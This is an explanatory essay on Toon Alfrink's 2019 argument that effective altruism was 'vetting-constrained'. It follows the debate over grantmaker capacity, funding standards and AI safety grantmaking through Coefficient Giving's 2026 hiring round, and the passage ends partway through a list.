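# "EA is vetting-constrained": Toon Alfrink's 2019 argument about grantmaker capacity

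## The 2019 post and its argument

Toon Alfrink's short essay *EA is vetting-constrained* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 9 March 2019. Alfrink argued that new projects in effective altruism and AI safety were going without funding because too few people were able to vet them, that is, to investigate each project and its people and decide whether to fund it. He thought there was plenty of money and plenty of people who wanted to do the work.

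Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. Its causes include global poverty, farm animal welfare and threats to humanity's long-term future. The last of these includes AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophe. Some members also do "meta" work, which builds up the movement itself.

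In 2019 the largest funder in effective altruism was Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving since late 2025), which advised the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna on their giving. EA Funds let ordinary donors pay into one of four themed funds and leave the choice of grants to that fund's managers. EA Grants, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), took applications from individuals and small teams, often for sums too small to be worth Open Philanthropy's attention. Few people chose grants at these organizations. Three associates had 722 applications to sort in one round of EA Grants, according to *Effective Altruism Grants project update*.

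### Short of money or short of people

For years before Alfrink's post, the movement had argued about which resource it lacked. Around 2012 the answer was money. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, recalled in its *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* that the movement then had interested people but hardly any funds, and that the charity's salaries started at around £15,000 a year.

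By the middle of the decade, 80,000 Hours thought talent had become a more pressing constraint than funding. Its article *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) defined a cause as constrained by a type of talent if one more paid worker with that talent would bring much more progress than a donation equal to the worker's salary. Part of its case was that Open Philanthropy, then granting only several tens of millions of dollars a year, might eventually give away $8 billion, while no comparable increase in skilled people was expected.

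The EA Forum's *Constraints on effective altruism* illustrates the difference between talent and funding constraints more plainly, using two organisations with ten staff each. The talent-constrained one has $5 million a year and has spent a year trying to hire without finding anyone suitable. The funding-constrained one has under $1 million, only enough to cover its current costs, though suitable people send it speculative applications.

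The figures behind the talent view came mostly from the movement's own managers. 80,000 Hours' *2018 talent gaps survey* (2018) drew on answers from 37 leaders, most of whom responded at a gathering in Oakland that June. They rated their organisations 2.8 out of 4 for talent constraint and 1.5 out of 4 for funding constraint. They were usually willing to give up several hundred thousand dollars in donations to have the right junior hire three years sooner. Asked which kinds of talent they would need more of over the next five years, the leaders most often picked operations staff, managers and generalist researchers for their own organisations. For the movement as a whole, they put government and policy experts first, with operations staff close behind. None of the 23 rows in the published table is for people who evaluate grants, so the survey was poorly suited to detecting a shortage of them.

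Readers took "talent-constrained" to mean that the movement wanted more applicants, and many of them applied. *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, which was circulating by late February 2019, describes one person's results. The pseudonymous author had ranked 16th of about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. Twenty applications in twelve months had taken seven or eight weeks of full-time work and produced no offer. The author knew several other people with similar records and similar results. Two of the applications were to grantmakers, which Alfrink was about to argue had too few people to vet projects. The author had reached a first interview to become an EA Grants evaluator at CEA, and had also applied for a research analyst post at Open Philanthropy.

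Jan Kulveit (2019) took up the same frustration in *What to do with people?* on 6 March. He complained that everyone in the movement ranked the options and then queued for the few at the top. He wanted people to break large problems into parts and hand the parts out through a "hierarchical networked structure". For funders, this meant more regranting, in which chosen individuals get a budget to make grants on their own judgement, and replacing the informal networks that grantmakers consulted with more formal panels of trusted experts. When a reader suggested that people could earn money and donate it, Kulveit asked how much more good work would happen if Open Philanthropy had an extra billion dollars.

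In April 2019, a month after Alfrink's post, 80,000 Hours put a notice on both its survey and its 2015 article, conceding that the term "talent gaps" had confused people and that naming the specific skills in short supply was more useful. Its clarification, *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*, added that many of the unfilled roles were in academia, policy and companies, outside the organisations everyone was applying to.

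### From delegation to vetting

Alfrink presented his post as a reply to Kulveit and to the job applicant. He opened with two premises he expected both of them to accept: effective altruism had billions of dollars, and many talented people wanted to work in it but could not. He estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organisations would gladly use the money to employ these people, and said he personally knew at least five founders of such organisations. He then asked why the movement was not growing when it had the money, the people and the organisations.

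Alfrink's answer started from Kulveit's picture of delegation and added a difficulty that Kulveit had passed over. Suppose a principal (the person or body with the resources) splits a problem into parts and gives each part to an agent. Even if the agent wants exactly what the principal wants, the principal still needs a way to tell whether the agent can do the job. Companies use hiring standards and performance reviews. Academics rely on prestige and rough metrics of quality, and in markets the money goes to whoever sells the most. On Alfrink's account, established EA organisations either hired people directly or had their grantmakers vet outside projects. The job applicant's case had shown how hard it was to get hired, and Alfrink thought grantmakers lacked the capacity to vet enough projects.

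Alfrink offered two explanations for why new organisations were not getting money. The "high standards" hypothesis was that grantmakers had assessed the newcomers and found them not good enough, perhaps because weak projects would damage the reputation the movement needed to influence governments and universities. The "vetting bottleneck" hypothesis was that grantmakers were too badly understaffed to find out in time whether the newcomers were good enough, so the safe course was to wait or to fund somebody established. Alfrink thought the truth was probably a combination. He also said that standards seemed too high to him, but called this opinion low-effort and off-topic. Whether to lower them became a separate dispute.

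Alfrink did not define "vetting-constrained", but the 80,000 Hours definition of talent constraint carries over well enough. By that definition, a field is vetting-constrained if one more hour of evaluation would do more good than spending the cost of that hour on further grants. This is a stricter claim than saying that grantmakers are busy, because busy grantmakers can still find nothing worth funding with an extra hour.

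Alfrink's main argument is meant to hold wherever funders set the bar, the minimum expected value a project must have for them to support it. He wrote that he would be very surprised if every established organisation did better work per extra dollar than every new one, yet funding appeared to go to the established ones over the new ones. Funders who selected on quality alone should end up supporting a mixture of the two, while selecting on familiarity would produce the pattern he thought he saw. The pattern was odder still because established organisations were the least short of money. He proposed scaling up vetting and funding more organisations, which would then hire the people who could not find jobs.

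### Four pieces of evidence

Alfrink labelled his evidence anecdotal and twice asked readers to prove him wrong. His most detailed example was a start-up that a funder had turned down after an interview. When pressed for feedback, the funder replied that it lacked the expertise to evaluate large-scale projects on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster), that another organisation was better placed to do so, and that it had therefore relied on the strength of the applicant's references. This supports the claim that vetting is a bottleneck, but Alfrink had described a shortage of staff, and this funder lacked knowledge that more staff with the same background would not have supplied. The funder may also have given this explanation to soften a refusal it had other reasons for.

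A second start-up approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which promised a decision in November, then in December, then after the holidays, and by March had still not replied. At one point it told the applicants that it did not "currently have the capacity to review your application sufficiently". This is the post's clearest evidence for a vetting bottleneck, because the funder itself cited a lack of capacity and had not judged the project. The deferrals also matter, because if several funders send their difficult cases to the same place, a shortage of evaluators there delays everyone.

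Alfrink next quoted a passage from 80,000 Hours on why donors were not giving more. It survives almost unchanged in the organization's *Grantmaking*, a career guide that still lists his post as further reading. 80,000 Hours attributes the problem to a lack of projects ready to fund, which it traces first to a shortage of qualified leaders to run them, and second to a shortage of grantmakers able to vet opportunities or start projects themselves. The second cause supports Alfrink's argument, but the first fits neither of his hypotheses. If good founders are rare, funders may have sensible standards and ample time and still find little to fund. Several grantmakers told him roughly this in the comments.

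Finally, Alfrink wrote that most of the EA Funds seemed to be going to "safe bets that don't need much vetting". He linked to an August 2018 payout, which EA Funds' grant report *July 2018* (2018) describes. Nick Beckstead, who then decided the grants for both the Long-Term Future Fund and the fund for meta work, divided about $1.44 million among five established organisations. He suggested they spend it on saving staff time, for instance through childcare or better electronics, because their work was "much less funding constrained than it used to be". Alfrink inferred that Beckstead knew of no good organisation that was short of money.

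There is some evidence for this. For his opinions of the five recipients, Beckstead referred readers to write-ups at Open Philanthropy, where he also worked. Open Philanthropy's page on a $510,000 grant to 80,000 Hours names him as one of two investigators. He therefore had no new investigating to do for these grants. But a manager who had examined every newcomer and judged none good enough to fund would have made the same grants, so the payout doesn't show whether the cause was a vetting bottleneck or high standards.

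It was also out of date. A commenter pointed out that the two payouts since August had included less established projects, and Alfrink acknowledges this in a parenthesis. EA Funds' grant report *November 2018* (2018) describes the Long-Term Future Fund's first round after Beckstead handed over to new managers. Of the $95,500 granted, $45,500 went to a summer school, a forecasting community and a small conference. EA Funds' grant report *March 2019* (2019) covers a $512,000 round of the meta fund, paid the day before Alfrink posted. More than half went to 80,000 Hours and Founders Pledge, but younger groups and one-off projects also received grants of $10,000 to $18,000, and the managers said they were actively looking for more early-stage work.

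The November report would have supported Alfrink's argument better than the one he linked. In it, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund wrote that they had seen many promising applications but "did not have time to evaluate sufficiently to decide to fund them". They estimated that they would have liked to give about $250,000 to smaller projects, more than five times what such projects received, and they left part of the fund's money unspent. This is limited evidence, though, because the managers had chosen a very short timetable to finish before the year-end donation season and expected to have more time in later rounds.

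EA Funds' grant report *April 2019* (2019) records that the same fund paid out $875,150 to 21 recipients on 21 March, twelve days after the post. Eighteen of them were named individuals with projects of their own. Applications had been open for about six weeks, so the post cannot have prompted the round. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, wrote that with even a little more time he would have talked at greater length with the applicant for a $10,000 grant. He recommended the grant anyway, partly because one that small seemed to need less checking. Alfrink had assumed that a funder who cannot vet applicants will hold back or pick somebody famous, but in this case Habryka accepted a small risk instead.

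### The unnamed organisations, and RAISE

The post's main weakness was that it did not list the 10 to 20 organisations, so nobody could check whether they would have cleared a reasonable bar. The claim that good projects were going unfunded therefore rested on Alfrink's own opinion of them. Both anecdotes gave the applicants' side, one from an unsuccessful team and one from a team still waiting. Applicants in that position have every reason to believe, sometimes correctly, that the funder did not look hard enough.

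Alfrink first published the post under the name "EA person". Because the account was new, the post waited hours for a moderator's approval, and commenters noted the irony. Asked why he was anonymous, Alfrink replied that he did not want to endanger the projects he was associated with by criticising people who might fund them. He did not expect a bad reaction, but others would have shared the risk. He offered to reveal his identity if the post was well received, and did so when a reader pointed to its upvotes and asked again who had written it. By July 2020, Vaidehi Agarwalla's *Collection of constraints in EA* (2020) listed the essay under his name.

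Alfrink's projects included RAISE (Road to AI Safety Excellence), which he ran to build an online course for future AI safety researchers. The project was based on the view that the field was short of talent. *Road To AI Safety Excellence*, a page on the forum LessWrong, put the field at about 100 researchers and called it "mostly talent-constrained". Alfrink later wrote in *RAISE post-mortem* that he had started the project as a Bachelor's student in the Netherlands "coming out of nowhere". RAISE stopped operating in June 2019, three months after his post about the vetting bottleneck.

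It is unknown whether Alfrink counted RAISE among his 10 to 20, but it was the kind of project he had in mind. When Chris Leong (2019) asked the forum *Why were people skeptical about RAISE?*, Habryka, a grantmaker, answered that the team seemed to have no experience of alignment research and to lack the technical background it was trying to teach. He was judging the project on its merits, which suggests high standards, or just ordinary ones. This is a single case, and Habryka gave his reasons only after the project had closed.

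Alfrink gave a different explanation in a note he added to his post-mortem in November 2021. He compared RAISE with the Cambridge AGI Safety Fundamentals course, a newer effort with much the same aim that looked set to succeed. The difference he saw was that the Cambridge organisers taught from existing materials, while RAISE had tried to write its own. He was surprised that money and senior staff had little to do with it, and perplexed that neither he nor anyone around him had thought of using existing materials. More vetting would have helped RAISE only if the person doing it had also suggested this.

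## Is evaluators' time scarce, or are good projects?

Whether a funder is vetting-constrained depends on how many good projects its evaluators have missed and how long it would take to find them. A hypothetical funder receives 200 applications in a year. Forty are above its bar, but nobody knows which, and investigating each application properly takes 30 hours. The staff have 3,000 hours, enough for 100 investigations, so if they work through the applications in random order, they find about 20 of the 40 good projects. Another 1,500 hours, at $100 an hour, would cost $150,000 and allow 50 more investigations, which would find about ten more good projects. The funder is vetting-constrained if the extra good from funding those ten, compared with what the same money would otherwise have done, is greater than the good from adding $150,000 to its grants.

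Now suppose the same staff, with the same applications, can read each one for an hour and safely discard half. This screen takes 200 hours, which leaves 2,800 hours, enough to investigate 93 of the 100 remaining applications. Those 100 include all 40 good ones, so the staff find about 37. Another 200 hours would find the last three, and after that a new evaluator would have nothing left to investigate.

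The number of good projects matters just as much. If only eight of the 200 applications were good enough to fund and the staff had no way to screen them first, each extra good project would take about 750 hours to find. In that case, a funder might do better to give more to the groups it already supports.

### What grantmakers reported from 2019 to 2021

The EA Meta Fund looked much like the funder with a good screen. Denise Melchin, who managed it, commented on *EA is vetting-constrained* that its first open application round had brought in far fewer applications than expected, and that she had time to vet more. The fund supported roughly a quarter of them. Melchin did not investigate about half because she was confident enough that they fell below the bar. The remaining quarter seemed borderline, and investigating them usually did not change her view. She concluded that meta work was short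 of mentoring and active outreach to founders. When asked a year later, she said that this was sadly still true and that the fund was getting about 12 applications per cycle.

Since Melchin did the initial investigations herself, this is good evidence that the fund had time to spare, but weaker evidence that she had missed nothing. Nobody went back to the half she had dismissed, and a person who looks at a borderline case twice is likely to reach the same opinion both times. All the fund's earlier grantees had come through its managers' personal network, so founders outside that network may not have thought of applying. Melchin also limited her claim to meta work and said other areas were different. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers had indeed run short of time a few months earlier.

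Claire Zabel, who had made grants at Open Philanthropy, thought Alfrink was roughly right but that vetting was not quite the bottleneck. Her team had already made some of the easiest grants, and each further one took more effort. Vetting took longer when the case for a grant was confusing or the people were unknown. Other teams needed advice or had to be persuaded to adopt a plan that served the funder's goals, and some projects took work to find. Often a single applicant presented several of these problems, with a vague idea and a need for help sharpening it and recruiting a team. Zabel wanted the movement to produce more experienced grantmakers and mentors.

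Zabel's reply means that the number of good projects in the invented example isn't fixed at 40. A grantmaker with a free week might turn a weak application into the forty-first. To that extent, "too few good projects" and "too few grantmakers" describe the same shortage. But the grantmaker then has to be able to improve projects as well as judge them, and people who can do both are harder to hire. Zabel gave no figures, so we can't tell how many weak projects her team could have made good enough with more time, or how long each would have taken.

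Kulveit thought the scarcest resource was the time of senior people with good judgement and knowledge of the field, whom grantmakers often have to consult about projects such as an ambitious AI alignment start-up. On this view, hiring more staff at the funders would help less than one might expect, because the new staff would send their questions to the same experts. Another commenter doubted that most projects needed such experts, arguing that venture capitalists are seldom leading experts in what they fund and that many EA funders also relied on things like the strength of the founding team. The two may have had different projects in mind, since Kulveit was discussing complex, long-term work and the commenter was discussing applications in general.

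People were still arguing over these replies in 2021. Under a post by Michael Aird on the movement's supply of researchers, a commenter cited Melchin, Zabel and Kulveit as evidence that EA was not very vetting-constrained, and said the real shortage was of good projects and people able to carry them out. Aird answered that only Melchin's comment supported this, and only for meta work. Zabel and Kulveit had been discussing which bottleneck was the biggest, and more vetting could be worthwhile even if vetting wasn't the biggest one. He also pointed out that grantmakers often don't estimate a project's value at all, because after a quick look they expect the estimate to take too long. They then reject the project without having found it to be bad.

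Aird was right about the logic, since a field can be vetting-constrained even if something else is scarcer. He later added that several managers of the EA Infrastructure Fund (formerly the Meta Fund) had described serious vetting constraints in a public question session. If he read them correctly, the fund was now evidence for Alfrink's argument, after being the best counterexample to it in 2019 and 2020.

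Peter Favaloro reported both shortages while he was making technical AI safety grants for Open Philanthropy. He wrote that his team had been too bottlenecked by grantmaking capacity for a year or two, partly because it struggled to hire technical grantmakers. But when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was surprised at "how few excellent, shovel-ready" grants it found. This is the right test, and the result is evidence against a large backlog of finished proposals, though a search for projects that are ready to fund would miss the half-formed ones that Zabel had described.

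### The case for more grantmakers in 2026

By 2026, people who had worked as grantmakers were making the argument Alfrink had made as an outsider. Julian Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide worked full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He called this a "20 minute low-confidence estimate" and put the total at perhaps 70 to 90 including programme leaders, advisers and people in neighbouring roles. These grantmakers directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and he expected the figure to pass $1 billion in 2026.

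Hazell had just spent two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team. He wrote that he regularly saw "plausibly-above-the-bar proposals" turned down or left waiting too long, mostly because the team lacked the staff to evaluate them. Promising ideas for new projects also went unexplored. He argued that more grantmakers would also bring in more money, since donors are more willing to give when somebody can find and vet good opportunities for them.

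This is better evidence than Alfrink had, because Hazell saw the queue from the inside. But the proposals were only plausibly above the bar, and he couldn't know how many were good because nobody had evaluated them properly, which was his complaint. He also didn't say how many proposals there were. He was writing to persuade people to become grantmakers, and was about to join another AI safety funder.

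Luke Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) made the same claim with larger sums. Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient's AI teams, expected Coefficient to move about $1 billion in AI grants that year from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. He thought a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient hired one fewer person, he wrote, that money would usually "just sit in an account for another year".

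The post was a job advertisement, and the $30 million is the amount a new hire would handle. The hire would add less than that, because colleagues would have made some of those grants anyway. Money left unspent for a year can also be spent the next, so the funder loses time rather than the money. Muehlhauser thinks time is very valuable now, because many employees of AI companies expect AI to take over AI research within a year or two. But the claim doesn't depend on the hire adding the full $30 million. A grantmaker who made that money do just 2% more good would add the equivalent of $600,000 in grants, which probably exceeds the cost of employing them.

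Much of the new staff's time was meant for active grantmaking, in which the funder looks for gaps in the field, designs a project to fill one and recruits a founder. Muehlhauser wrote that this takes far more staff time per dollar than judging incoming proposals or renewing old grants. Coefficient had closed a call for proposals on AI governance to make room for it, although he would have liked the staff to do both. The shortage had therefore changed since 2019, when Alfrink described founders waiting for somebody to vet their projects. Coefficient was now turning some of those founders away so that its grantmakers could recruit others.

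Coefficient lacked applicants who met its standards for a grantmaker, not people who wanted the job. It extended the deadline because too few people had applied, but it received over 1,500 applications, according to a Coefficient email that a rejected candidate later posted.

### Twenty-eight workers per grantmaker

A commenter under Muehlhauser's post tried to check the claim with a rough calculation. They extrapolated from earlier counts to get about 1,400 people working full-time on AI safety, and used Hazell's estimate to get about 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker. If an average organisation has ten employees, each grantmaker has about three organisations to look after, which didn't sound like much to the commenter. The true load seemed to them even lighter, because many of the 1,400 work for AI companies or governments and need no grants, and established groups mostly need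 renewals.

A Coefficient grantmaker, speaking personally, replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio was the wrong one to look at. The grantmaker said the relevant group was people who could be working on AI safety if somebody funded them, and that much of Coefficient's grantmaking aims to draw them in. Renewals also take time when the grantmaker helps with key hires or pushes a group to be more ambitious. The commenter was not convinced, and argued that if there were one grantmaker for every worker, surely everyone would agree that some grantmakers should do the work themselves. The commenter added that "people who could be working on AI safety" might include nearly everybody, and that if money was plentiful and projects were scarce, perhaps grantmakers should be starting projects.

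The figure of 28 is also very uncertain. Hazell's range of 30 to 60 grantmakers would put it between 23 and 47. Even an exact ratio would tell us little about whether evaluators' time is scarce, because it counts people who already have jobs, while the value of another grantmaker depends on projects that nobody has funded yet. The invented funder could have had any number of existing grantees in either version of the example. The calculation does show that checking on current grantees can't account for the shortage, so if 50 people are too few, it must be because new projects take up so much of their time.

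### Does active grantmaking work?

Another commenter under the same post took this thought further. When strong applicants and money are both plentiful, a funder needs more grantmakers to assess the applications. But the commenter thought that AI safety in 2026 had plenty of money and few strong applicants. In that case, more grantmakers would help only if they could create good projects, and the commenter had seen no evidence to justify confidence that they could. Building up a field is usually hard, and the money might do more good in ordinary programmes that train and recruit people.

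Funders have published little that would settle this. Muehlhauser reported "strong success" with active grantmaking and said that much of it came from finding founders outside Coefficient's network, but he named none of them. Hazell wrote that many of the most impressive successes he knew of were too sensitive to describe. His main public example was MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was a student side project, and it now takes around 100 people at a time, several times a year. But the students had the idea, and the funder backed it early. MATS is therefore good evidence for making small grants to unproven people, but much weaker evidence that a funder can think up an organisation and then find somebody to run it.

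EA Funds drew a different lesson in 2026, when it announced the Transformative AI Fund, the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund. It said the field lacked organisations. Courses and fellowships produce people who want to work on AI safety, but far fewer programmes help anyone start an organisation that could employ them. Good founders are rare, but the number of people who try depends partly on how hard it is to try, and most face months of uncertain fundraising when they could have a safe job. A first grant of $25,000 can determine whether a pilot happens. EA Funds also wanted to take applications from anyone, because it thought that funders who begin with their own list of needed projects will miss ideas they would never have thought to ask for.

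Acting on this view would create a great deal of work for evaluators, though it sounds like a rival to Muehlhauser's. The new fund's grants will typically be under $150,000. At $150,000 each, it would take 200 of them to spend the $30 million that Muehlhauser expects a single new hire to move. Another commenter on his post observed that a funder's legal and administrative costs rise with the number of grants, whatever their size. EA Funds wrote that this kind of early funding needs more evaluators as well as more organisations. It disagrees with Coefficient over whether evaluators should spend their time on open applications or on recruiting founders for projects the funder has already chosen.

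### How the answer moved with the money

All these arguments depend on the funder having money left over. Suppose the invented funder can afford only 15 grants. It already finds 20 good projects with its 3,000 hours. Another 1,500 hours would let it choose the best 15 out of 30 instead of out of 20. That is an improvement, but probably a much smaller one than funding ten more projects.

In 2021 Aird and the commenter he was debating could both assume that funders had plenty of money. More arrived in 2022 from the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed that November, the Future Fund's staff resigned, and the movement, including the Long-Term Future Fund, was soon short of money. An extra evaluator was less useful when funders had less to give, however many good applications were still unread.

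Money can also be scarce for some projects and plentiful for others. Coefficient Giving tells prospective donors that it sometimes finds outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures decides not to support. Those projects have already passed vetting but still need a donor.

By late 2026 most people in the field expected much more funding. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both listed their shares. That is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. EA Funds cited Nan Ransohoff's estimate of $37 billion to $100 billion a year, with much of the early spending going towards a safe transition to advanced AI. In October, Anthropic announced a public benefit fund that would hold 5% of its shares,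 worth $100 billion if the company were valued at $2 trillion (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). OpenAI's foundation already held a stake worth about $130 billion.

Only part of this money will go to the kind of project Alfrink had in mind. Berger's figure is a projection for all American philanthropy. Anthropic mentioned AI's effect on jobs as one possible use of its fund, and said its safety research would continue inside the company. But $1 billion a year was already more than Coefficient's grantmakers could comfortably spend, so even a small share of the new money would make evaluators' time scarcer.

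Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and within days people in the field were comparing the situation to 2022. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, saw signs of a return to that year's "freewheeling regranting" and asked which grants had done the most harm. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, written for the EA Forum's Funding Strategy Week, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted had got an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspected that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another major AI safety donor, were also heavily invested in AI. If so, a crash would hit the old donors as well as the new ones. Another reply suggested that a crash might not matter so much, because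 money for AI safety would be worth much less if AI progress had stalled.

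## Should funders hire more evaluators or lower the bar?

A commenter on *EA is vetting-constrained* pointed out that how much vetting a funder needs depends on its standards. A funder with arbitrarily low standards doesn't need to vet anybody, while one with arbitrarily high standards could vet forever and find nothing to support. So a funder that can't get through its applications may need more staff, or its bar may be too high. The commenter suspected that the bar was too high, and thought that too much worry about EA's reputation was making it harder to innovate.

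"Lowering the bar" can mean accepting projects that the funder expects to do less good, or accepting less evidence that a project meets the same standard. The second saves evaluators' time more directly. Suppose again that 200 people apply, that 40 of their projects are good and the rest achieve nothing, and that investigating each one takes 30 hours at $100 an hour. If every applicant wants $50,000, a grant made without investigation wastes $40,000 on average, so a $3,000 investigation is clearly worth the money. If every applicant wants $3,000, the investigation costs as much as the grant, and the funder does better to fund everybody, provided the good projects do enough good to make up for the other four in five. Under these assumptions, investigating saves money on average only when the grants are larger than $3,750.

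In May 2026 a commenter called Buhl asked Coefficient why it wanted more grantmakers when it could investigate less rigorously. Hazell replied in June that AI safety funders already seemed to be investigating less rigorously than a year earlier, though he called this a subjective impression. Less rigour would help with queued applications but would do much less for active grantmaking, because a funder can't approve a project that nobody has proposed.

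### When funders defer to one another

The commenter who thought standards were too high also suggested an "easy fix", which was for grantmakers to defer to each other less. The commenter compared the deferrals Alfrink had described to allowing only one venture capital fund in Silicon Valley, which would be one of the worst things anyone could do to entrepreneurship there.

The benefit of independent judgement can be large. If each of four funders has a 50% chance of recognising a good but unusual project, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them funds it is 94%. If three defer to the fourth, the chance falls to 50%. Real funders would gain less, because people who share friends and assumptions tend to overlook the same projects.

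Having several independent funders also makes it easier for a harmful project to find money. If each funder has a 10% chance of mistaking such a project for a good one, the chance that at least one of four funders will support it is 34%. This is an example of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the outcome depends on the most optimistic person because any one of several people can act alone.

Zabel suspected that lowering Open Philanthropy's bar would be "bad for the world", but said she didn't want to explain why, or couldn't easily do so. A reader asked her whether it was bad that other funders, perhaps with lower thresholds, sometimes paid for projects that Open Philanthropy had deliberately declined to fund.

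*Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023) discusses that problem from the perspective of a Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) manager. Adverse selection here means that the projects still looking for money include a disproportionate number that well-informed funders have already turned down. Linch's anonymised examples include an academic who presented a line of research as new, though a scientist in a neighbouring field said it was common there. Other applicants had produced nothing with an earlier grant, or faced credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data. Several donors said they had funded a project because they were confident the LTFF would fund it and they could do so faster. The LTFF had already rejected some of these projects.

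These cases show that a funder can refuse a project because of information a new donor lacks. They don't show how often this happens. Linch chose them partly because they illustrated the risks, and wrote that most rejected projects just didn't seem worth the money. In one case the caution was a mistake. While Linch was looking into worries about an applicant, another funder paid for the project, apparently without the same checks, and as far as Linch could later tell, none of the worries came true.

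Austin Chen, who helped run the regranting site Manifund, replied to Linch that such funding resembled early investment in start-ups, where missing one enormous success is worse than backing 99 failures. Jeff Kaufman objected that an investor can lose only the money invested, while a grant can fund harm, for example by paying someone who spreads dangerous information or who argues for a cause so badly that people turn against it. Chen replied that if one project in 100 is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 and the rest about zero, funding all of them gives +600. If instead two are worth +1,000 and three are worth −1,000, the total is −1,000, and careful filtering matters a great deal.

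Chen believed the first distribution was closer to the truth and that the best projects often look unpromising at the start. His example was his own company, Manifold, which looked "pretty sketchy" when it won an early grant and which other funders had turned down. But people rarely talk about the sketchy applicants who failed, and neither Chen nor Kaufman had data on how common harmful projects are. Who is right also depends on the type of work. A bad online course mostly wastes money, while a bad project in biosecurity or political advocacy could do damage that later grants couldn't undo.

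### Sharing what funders already know

Funders could avoid some bad grants without raising the bar if they shared what they learned about applicants. Suppose a funder investigates a random half of the 200 applications and funds the 20 good projects it finds. Of the 180 applicants still looking for money, only 20 have good projects, or one in nine, and all 20 are among the 100 that nobody has investigated. If the funder told a new donor which 100 those were, the donor's chance of picking a good project would go back up to one in five.

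In 2019, someone working on the EA Angel Group, a network of individual donors, wanted EA Grants to share its applications. They reported the objection that a funder that has supported every project it thinks good will believe the rest should go unfunded, and so will not want to share them. They replied that EA funders were unlikely to be that accurate, since even successful venture capital firms regularly turn down companies that later become worth billions. The objection is also weak when a funder is short of time, because it will have left many applications unfunded without judging them.

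By 2023 the LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had been comparing notes for about a year, though privacy rules and the sensitivity of the information made this hard for most applications. Chen had consulted other funders on only two of about 20 Manifund grants, because each check slowed the decision and interrupted someone. Another commenter worried that a private network would spread one person's subjective opinion to every funder, bringing back the deference that more independent funders were supposed to fix. Linch suggested sharing information another funder couldn't easily find out, such as an outside expert's comments on an applicant's work, but not the fact that a proposal had fallen below the LTFF's threshold.

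### Who can judge a project?

A funder that hires more evaluators still has to find people with good judgement. Kulveit thought they must be senior experts, and noted that even junior experts would hesitate to endorse an ambitious or complex proposal. Some projects do need senior experts, but for others evaluators can judge the founding team, as venture capitalists do.

Kulveit's view is most plausible for research agendas and for projects that try to change the strategy of a whole field, because a capable and honest team can spend years on an idea that an expert would have recognised as mistaken or dangerous. The venture capital comparison fits conferences, training programmes and support services better, since the plan is usually easy to understand and the main uncertainty is whether the team can carry it out. But evaluating a training programme can also take expertise. Habryka complained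 that RAISE's team lacked the technical background it was trying to teach, and a grantmaker needs some technical background to notice that. Venture capitalists also learn from their mistakes faster than grantmakers can, because a start-up's finances eventually show whether it was a good investment.

One commenter under the 2019 post suggested that junior evaluators decide the cases they can handle and send the rest to senior ones. This would save the senior evaluators' time, provided the juniors can tell which cases are beyond them. The academic in Linch's example had a proposal that sounded promising, and Linch caught the problem only by looking for a scientist to ask. That scientist didn't have to be a leader in AI safety. A commenter in 2026 pointed out that funders elsewhere routinely use part-time outside reviewers, and wondered how much EA organisations did. For many technical questions,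 using such reviewers seems cheaper than hiring another full-time grantmaker, although independent ones may be hard to find in a small field.

### Coefficient's hiring round in 2026

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes served as a temporary evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), had two objections to Muehlhauser's post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He had earlier asked Hazell why funders couldn't hire some of the many bright young people who wanted such jobs, and had understood him to say that they needed about six years of experience. If so, Alexander wrote, the advertisements should say so, because otherwise thousands of clever people would put effort into applying to an organisation that wanted none of them. He had stopped urging friends to answer such appeals for this reason.

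He also objected to the claim that money would go unspent because there were too few grantmakers. He immediately named five organisations, including the AI evaluation group METR and the training programme MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. SFF's temporary evaluators spend a month or two looking into groups like these and then move millions of dollars. He argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and that if the job is too hard for this to work, SFF is doing harm and should stop.

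Muehlhauser replied that generalist posts often suited people straight out of university, and named four members of his team who had moved a lot of money within 18 months of joining. (A later commenter observed that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford.) But inexperienced staff need managers, and Coefficient had few. He also said it didn't hire anyone below a high bar for "fit for the role", so rounds often ended with fewer hires than planned. He gave only one of the several reasons for that bar, which was that management time was scarce. A commenter doubted that a shortage of management time could justify leaving millions unspent, and another asked why Coefficient didn't hire more managers.

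A high hiring bar is reasonable up to a point, because a new grantmaker's mistakes can be expensive and hard for a busy manager to spot, and a poor hire may use up more of experienced colleagues' time than they add. But by Muehlhauser's own figures, a grantmaker handles over $30 million a year. Leaving a post empty would be better only if Coefficient expected a slightly weaker candidate to take up a lot of colleagues' time or choose grants quite badly.

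On the unfunded organisations, Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a group that Coefficient liked might still need money:

- The group wanted a wider range of funders, and money from outside Coefficient was scarcer.
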